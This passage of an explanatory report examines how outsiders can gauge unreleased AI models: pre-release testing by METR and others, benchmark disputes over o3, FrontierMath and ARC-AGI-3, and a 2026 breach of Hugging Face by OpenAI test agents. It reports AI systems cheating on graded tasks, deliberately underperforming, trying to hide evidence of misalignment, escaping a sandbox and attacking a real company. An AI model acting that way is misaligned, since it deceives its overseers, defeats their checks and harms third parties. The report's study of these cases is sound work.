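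*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on how much a good estimate of compute would improve a forecast. It compares six methods of predicting benchmark scores, some of which start from a model's training compute and others from its release date. The methods predict scores either directly or through a general measure of ability, such as a model's arena rating. The researchers backtested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard, checking how well a method fitted to earlier models would have predicted later ones.

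"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" estimated a model's arena rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. This method needed no information about compute, which would have been hard to use anyway because most developers of closed models don't publish it. The paper predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best scores at the time. With release date as its only input, the forecast was about six points too high. The researchers had warned that it might be too low, because it ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer while they answer.

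Estimates for the closed models of 2026 rest on even weaker evidence than the estimate for GPT-4.5. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but this prediction doesn't specify how much more. Anthropic's accounts allow a very rough calculation. If its final training runs took between 10% and 23% of the $5.9 billion, as at the other three companies, they cost about $0.6 to $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy 4 to 10 × 10^26 FLOP for all of Anthropic's new models together.

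That range overlaps with the estimate for GPT-4.5 alone, a model OpenAI trained two years earlier that was far less capable than the Claude models of 2026. The calculation could easily be off by several times, since Anthropic trains on several kinds of chip and may divide its budget quite differently.

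## What do outside testers see before release?

Developers invite a few organisations to run a model before the public can use it. These testers can set the model tasks and count how many it completes, so they don't have to guess what it can do from the number of chips used to train it. But the developer decides who gets access, for how long and to which version, and it often has a say in what the testers publish.

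The best-known tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that mainly measures how well models do long technical tasks on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deceptive behaviour. Governments test models through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The testing was voluntary.

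### Terms of access

The same tester can get very different terms. METR (2026) reported in June on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) had an unpaid agreement with Anthropic for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A longer review inside Anthropic, the third case in the table, led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

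| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Review inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 June 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Access | The final model and a "railfree" version through an API, with raw reasoning | The model through an API, for 10 business days | 11 weeks with internal data, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews |
| Developer's say over the text | OpenAI had to approve it | Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

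"Railfree" presumably describes a model without the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. Testers need such a version because a model that refuses a hacking task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Raw reasoning is the unedited text a model writes while it works on a problem. Testers can use it to see how the model reached an answer and whether it detected that it was being tested.

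METR understood OpenAI's approval of the Sol report as a check for confidential information, and said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under such terms, an alarming conclusion in a published report is strong evidence, but a report without one is weaker evidence that the testers found nothing alarming.

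Outsiders can also test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. Both parties approved the code, and then the model's weights and the test questions entered the enclave encrypted. Flash-Lite was a small model already on sale, but a developer could use the same method for an unreleased one.

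### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled contractors first attempt most of the tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve can be written as

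chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope).

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 would complete a 30-minute task 80% of the time and an eight-hour task 20% of the time.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors had no prior knowledge of the projects, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. An experienced employee might finish the same task sooner.

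The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

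### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, and a few lucky runs can move the estimate by many hours. METR therefore calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

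The time horizon of frontier models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the interval for Mythos Preview covers about 11 months of progress. An outsider could not use such an imprecise measurement to tell whether a developer is six months ahead.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

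| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done properly, but it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

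METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. An outsider who had already used the trend baseline therefore learned little about Sol's general ability from METR's conclusion, although the cheating was new information.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the first results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The paper covers only public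 models, so these results don't show how well an unreleased model would do.

### One name, several versions

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a computer network. In April 2026, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint, or saved version of the model, succeeded in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better. If the two were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. But a tester still has to state which checkpoint it used. Both versions were called "Mythos Preview", so someone who read in May that it succeeded 30% of the time would have had an outdated figure.

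METR's estimate of 16 hours has the same problem, because it also came from an early version. Training can continue while testers work, so the developer may already have a better checkpoint when the results appear. If the developer released that checkpoint under the same name, outsiders could easily mistake the old score for the released model's.

### Why a score can be too low

A test that is too easy can't show how much stronger a new model is. Anthropic had this problem in its February 2026 risk report. Its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of independent work, so it relied on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes. METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

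A model may also score badly because testers haven't found the best way to use it. METR first tries each model on a small set of tasks to choose a harness and fix avoidable errors. It then does about 1,000 runs, and people check suspicious results by hand. This takes at least one to two weeks, so ten business days with Opus 5.5 left little time to try different tools or instructions. A developer's staff can spend months trying them. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, which should have reduced the advantage OpenAI's staff had over METR.

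Testers also have to consider whether a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. In 2024, Apollo Research showed that some models deliberately did worse on arithmetic questions after reading that they would lose their mathematical ability if they scored highly. The experiment gave the models an unusual reason to underperform, so it shows that they can, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests.

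METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model with a cleaner record could be more worrying if it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported a case in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't settle this question, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

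All these problems can make a model look weaker than it is, so a legitimate high score is better evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. A model can also look stronger than it is, for instance if it saw the questions in training, which testers try to prevent by using held-out questions.

Developers also choose which models to submit, and even a perfect test of one model reveals nothing about a stronger one that the company kept back. METR doesn't promise full coverage, and its horizon page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as models without a published figure. Its policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate, so outsiders usually learn the figure too late to serve as an early warning. Sol's results were an exception, appearing 13 days before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT.

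### Embedded evaluators

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026), Holz gave the companies credit for reporting this but argued that outsiders could not have discovered, reproduced or verified it. He wrote that the results of pre-release evaluations are largely inaccessible outside the companies that produce them. His objection applies even to an honest report by a competent tester, because readers without access to the model can't repeat the test.

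The next month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could watch a model during training and ask staff about it, instead of receiving one finished version for two weeks. Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

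Earlier in the negotiations, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over whole reports.

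By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was redacted.

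Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three planned tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, also has a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation, and Anthropic will pay for it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

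### Reviews of models used only internally

Before these pledges, in February and March 2026, METR had already tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. The pilot focused on misaligned agents, so it was not designed to measure how far the internal models were ahead of public ones.

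For its November report on Anthropic, METR's staff saw data on three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, labeled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any public model. Outsiders can't match them with names found in code, because Anthropic gave METR labels that differ from its internal codenames.

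METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's private version of the ECI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included the newer, unreleased models.

This makes the fear of a faster trend more credible. Claude Opus 4.7 had fallen back close to Anthropic's old trend line, which suggested that Mythos was a one-time jump. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a one-time jump still explains the public models' results, but not once the internal models are included. METR cautions that the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually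 slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity gains can differ from the company's overall gain.

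Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions especially frustrated critics who doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

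The doubt is reasonable because METR, though it takes no payment for such work, would lose its access if Anthropic stopped inviting it. METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public more than once, which suggests that it isn't only trying to please the company. It criticised the February report, and it wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

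If METR's estimate is right, the trend baseline for Anthropic needs to be higher. Its earlier models gained about 14 points a year on its private index, so a six-month lead meant about 7 points. At 1.9 times that pace, the same lead means about 13 points, and METR's interval gives a range of about 10 to 20. Points on the private index don't convert exactly into public ones, and METR didn't measure the pace at other companies. Still, a rumoured 10-point gap between an unreleased Anthropic model and its best public one, which would have suggested an unusual lead a year earlier, is now roughly what an outsider should expect from an ordinary six-month lead.

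## What do private benchmarks show about unreleased models?

Developers are much more willing to publish benchmark scores than the kind of evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, because a single number reveals nothing about how they built a model. The score is also hard to fake if the developer has never seen the questions. But even an accurate score for an unreleased model can mislead outsiders, as happened with OpenAI's o3.

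### Who holds the questions

Testers can keep their questions secret to different degrees. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, uses three kinds of question set. In its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver works out the rule connecting the grids in each pair and applies it to a new grid.

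Anyone can download the public puzzles and train a model on them. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private ones, but it has to send them to developers' servers to test commercial models. The fully private puzzles stay on machines that the organisers control, and contestants submit programs to run there. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best program in the 2025 contest, which attracted 1,455 teams, scored 24% on the private puzzles of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

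Frontier developers don't hand over their models for testing on fully private benchmarks, so scores for unreleased models usually come from semi-private sets or from the developer's own tests.

A developer can still get secret questions. It could recover them from its server logs after a test. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* put the odds at at least two to one against OpenAI doing this, citing bad publicity, uneasy employees and internal privacy rules. A developer could also pay for the benchmark and receive the questions under the contract. Once it has the questions, it can benefit without training on them by running the test after each change to its methods and keeping the changes that raise the score.

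### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, four months before customers could use it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview version had scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% on the benchmark. The preview reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it on the same 100 puzzles and reported the scores in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

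| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | High reasoning | No valid score |

At the high setting, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got about 30 (82%) right. Its score on all 100 could have been from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so 82% was probably much too high.

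Both models answered the same questions, so the questions can't explain the drop from 75.7% to 53%. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, could not use as much computing power as the preview, and had been tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, but had not trained the released version directly on ARC puzzles.

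Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these causes. The preview gained only 12 points from 172 times the computing power, which suggests that a smaller budget doesn't explain the whole 23-point drop. But the released model also gained 12 points from low to medium reasoning, so extra computing power may matter more when the budget is small.

The December result was good evidence that OpenAI had a system with a new level of ability at these puzzles, but a poor forecast of what customers would get. ARC Prize estimated that the 87.5% run cost $4,560 per puzzle, whereas it could pay a person about $5 to solve one. A developer can afford to spend that much on a demonstration, or on a few important problems of its own, but hardly any customer would.

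### Why OpenAI and Epoch AI got different FrontierMath scores

OpenAI also announced a score for o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. According to the news site BusinessGhana, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while other models solved less than 2%. In Epoch AI's own results, which *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates to 18 April 2025, the released model scored about 10%. The 25% figure got the attention, although OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

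Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or different problems. OpenAI's score may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. The choice of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the scores. The released o3 scored 10% on the 290 problems, or about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, it would have scored only 16% on that set.

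Extra attempts can raise scores on this benchmark substantially. Epoch AI later pooled many FrontierMath runs, including 32 by GPT-5. The best single run solved 29% of the problems, but 57% were solved in at least one run. A developer can't normally claim the higher figure because it would need a way to pick out the right answers, but it can get part of the benefit by taking a vote among the model's attempts.

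Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs and found that most agreed closely, so the gap between 25% and 10% doesn't show that developers usually inflate their scores. But Epoch AI needed access to the models to make this comparison. Outsiders had to wait four months to check o3, and then they tested a different version.

### Who owned FrontierMath

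Many people had assumed that only Epoch AI held the FrontierMath problems. On the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. The next month, a contractor complained in a LessWrong post that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also said that OpenAI had a "verbal agreement" with Epoch not to train on the problems.

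Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch was finishing a hold-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch could publish results for any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

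The hold-out set wasn't ready in time to check the December score of 25%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January that his team was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 independently, though he personally believed the score was legitimate. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The later score of 10% doesn't contradict this denial, since differences in computing power and harness could account for much of the gap.

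The economist Paul Romer still objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own the questions in the hold-out set too. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. Romer wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. Epoch later withheld more from OpenAI in Tier 4, its hardest group of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch kept the other 20 and their solutions to itself.

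Small hold-out sets can reveal only large differences. A model that can solve 25% of such problems will usually score between 13% and 37% on a set of 50, just by chance. Testers would notice if a model had memorised most of the answers outside the hold-out set, but they could easily miss an advantage of five or ten percentage points.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. The blogger ddxgz noted that early AI scores were very low, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it on the same semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

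The two scores came from different harnesses. A game takes many turns, and the model has to retain what it has learned. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long conversations.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
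|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The model had been limited mostly by its memory between turns, which better software could fix without further training. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best score compared with $26,000 without it.

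Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score, unlike Astra's, came from the Standard harness, and admits that The Next Web's own launch coverage made the same mistaken comparison. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that preserving Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations also raised its score substantially. If those settings tripled the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%, still far behind Astra.

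The Standard score is more useful to outsiders comparing developers. The adapter score is a better guide to what OpenAI's staff can do with an internal model, because they can use whatever software suits the model best. Leaked scores of 63% and 99% could both be accurate for the same model.

### Two open problems or five

Epoch AI built a test from open problems, so no developer could have the answers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who corrected OpenAI's Erdős claim in 2025, chose 68 Erdős problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, the language used for the Riemann proof. It got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

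Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved five problems across all attempts.

Astra solved the two original problems in all ten attempts, so its benchmark score was not luck. It solved the other three only in some attempts, and each of those solutions cost more than $300. The five solutions took over $220,000 of computing power, an average of about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the benchmark run. Epoch's 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

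Even the fixed budget was hard to enforce for an unreleased model. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts meant to stop at $300 had spent $545 to $572. They recalculated the costs and removed a third solution, which had cost $405. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra had planned its work around a display that overstated the remaining budget.

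These failures are as useful to outsiders as the successes. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would be far above Epoch's 3%, but ten from 500 would be roughly in line with it.

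A list that somebody else chose in advance partly solves this problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from the over 700 proofs that OpenAI had produced with an unreleased model and published that month. Since Bloom had fixed the list in August, outsiders could see what share of it the model had solved, but they still couldn't tell what the solutions had cost.

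### What to ask about a score

Anyone who sees a score for an unreleased model should ask:

- Which version produced it, and does the developer plan to sell that version?
- Who ran the test, and who had the questions and solutions beforehand?
- How many attempts did the model get, and at what cost? GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight when Epoch combined them.
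- Which harness did the testers use, and did the competing models use the same one?
- How many other problems or benchmarks did the developer try without publishing the results?

If the developer can't or won't answer, the score may still show that the model can do something new. But the o3 and Astra cases suggest that the same model, or one sold under the same name, could score 20 to 40 points lower under other conditions, which is often more than the gap between one generation and the next.

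### When models reach the top score

Even good answers to all these questions help little once a test has become too easy. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. On an S-shaped curve like the one behind the ECI, an improvement that would raise a model's score from 50% to 67% would raise a score of 98% only to 99%, a gain of half a problem on a test with about 50 problems. OpenAI could now have a much stronger internal model whose scores on these tests would look the same.

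Benchmarks also reach this point much sooner than they used to. OpenAI's models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months. Testers can still compare how efficiently models solve the tasks, though this measures a different kind of progress from solving harder ones. For example, at its maximum setting with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of the game levels it completed.

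Test designers can write harder questions, but they usually judge difficulty using models they have access to, so a stronger internal model might get nearly everything right on the first day. Unsolved problems stay hard for longer, and a developer doesn't have to pay for them. For example, a grant from Schmidt Sciences supported Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of open problems. But Adamczewski and Bloom say that an estimated 10–40% of its problems can't be solved in the required form, so the highest possible score is unknown.

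The Erdős benchmark has a different weakness. Later models may learn published solutions in training, so Epoch plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends. If Epoch excluded all 17 solved so far, 51 would remain. Astra has solved none of those, so a later model could be much better than Astra and still score zero.

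## What do accidents and other effects in the outside world reveal?

Benchmark scores reach outsiders only if a developer or tester publishes them. But a model that can use the internet may leave traces on computers its developer doesn't control, such as a victim's security logs, code that other programmers can read, or reports of software flaws. The developer can't easily delete these traces and may not know about them.

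The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published detailed accounts and METR investigated separately, so outsiders can compare what Hugging Face saw with what only OpenAI knew.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to pick out real threats from the many alerts in its security logs, and several alerts together exposed the intrusion. It cut off the attackers on 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

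On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had got into several groups of the company's servers over a weekend, taken passwords and reached a limited set of internal data. The company did not know which model the system used, but suggested it could have been either an open-weight model without restrictions or a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed. It reported the attack to the police.

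OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can turn software flaws into working attacks, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) found a previously unknown flaw in its software and got online. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, using passwords that other people had accidentally published and new flaws in those systems.

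OpenAI describes in its technical report how slowly it connected the attack to its own models. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network led it to investigate the agents. On 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords among the files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, as Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced this the next day.

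OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test but let the test continue.

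### What outsiders learned about the model

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Readers could easily take this to mean OpenAI's next product. In the blog post *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident*, Lex (2026) guessed "maybe GPT 6?". A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

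OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added in August that the prototype was comparable in scale to Sol. The technical report says OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Outsiders would probably never have found this model by searching app code for model names or looking for anonymous test versions, because OpenAI wasn't preparing to launch it.

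The breach was also good evidence of what such models can do. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers. The UK AI Security Institute had already found that models such as Sol could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. The breach showed outsiders that these skills also worked against a real company's defences.

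But the attack was a group effort. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. METR concluded that the group had reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face also made a basic mistake about the test they were taking. Many of their tasks were impossible, and most of the agents had already worked out the expected answers by cheating. They believed that ExploitGym's automatic scorer would check how they had got those answers, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

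It is harder to tell how much better the prototype was than Sol. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the prototype and about 5% were copies of Sol. This split suggests a large gap in ability, but it also depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI was running. The prototype was also trained when agents could use an earlier message board, so it may have been more likely to look for one. Sol's agents also reproduced one of the main break-in methods themselves.

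The claim that the prototype was "even more capable" still rests largely on OpenAI's word, because OpenAI had locked the prototype away and METR could not run it. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on copies of Sol for much of the analysis, which they warned might exaggerate how impressive the agents were. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report.

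### Could Hugging Face have recognised a stronger model?

Hugging Face had good clues about who attacked it. Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, according to OpenAI's report. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later analysis in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, including submissions to an evaluation. An ordinary criminal would have little reason to submit answers to an AI benchmark. With more time, Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI on its own, but people who had read only the public statement of 16 July could not have.

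The logs were much less useful for judging how capable the model was, because a large group of weaker agents can achieve the same result as a smaller group of stronger ones. Suppose that an attack requires three discoveries, and that each agent of a weaker model has a 1 in 500 chance of making any one of them. The numbers are invented, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 700 agents makes a given discovery is

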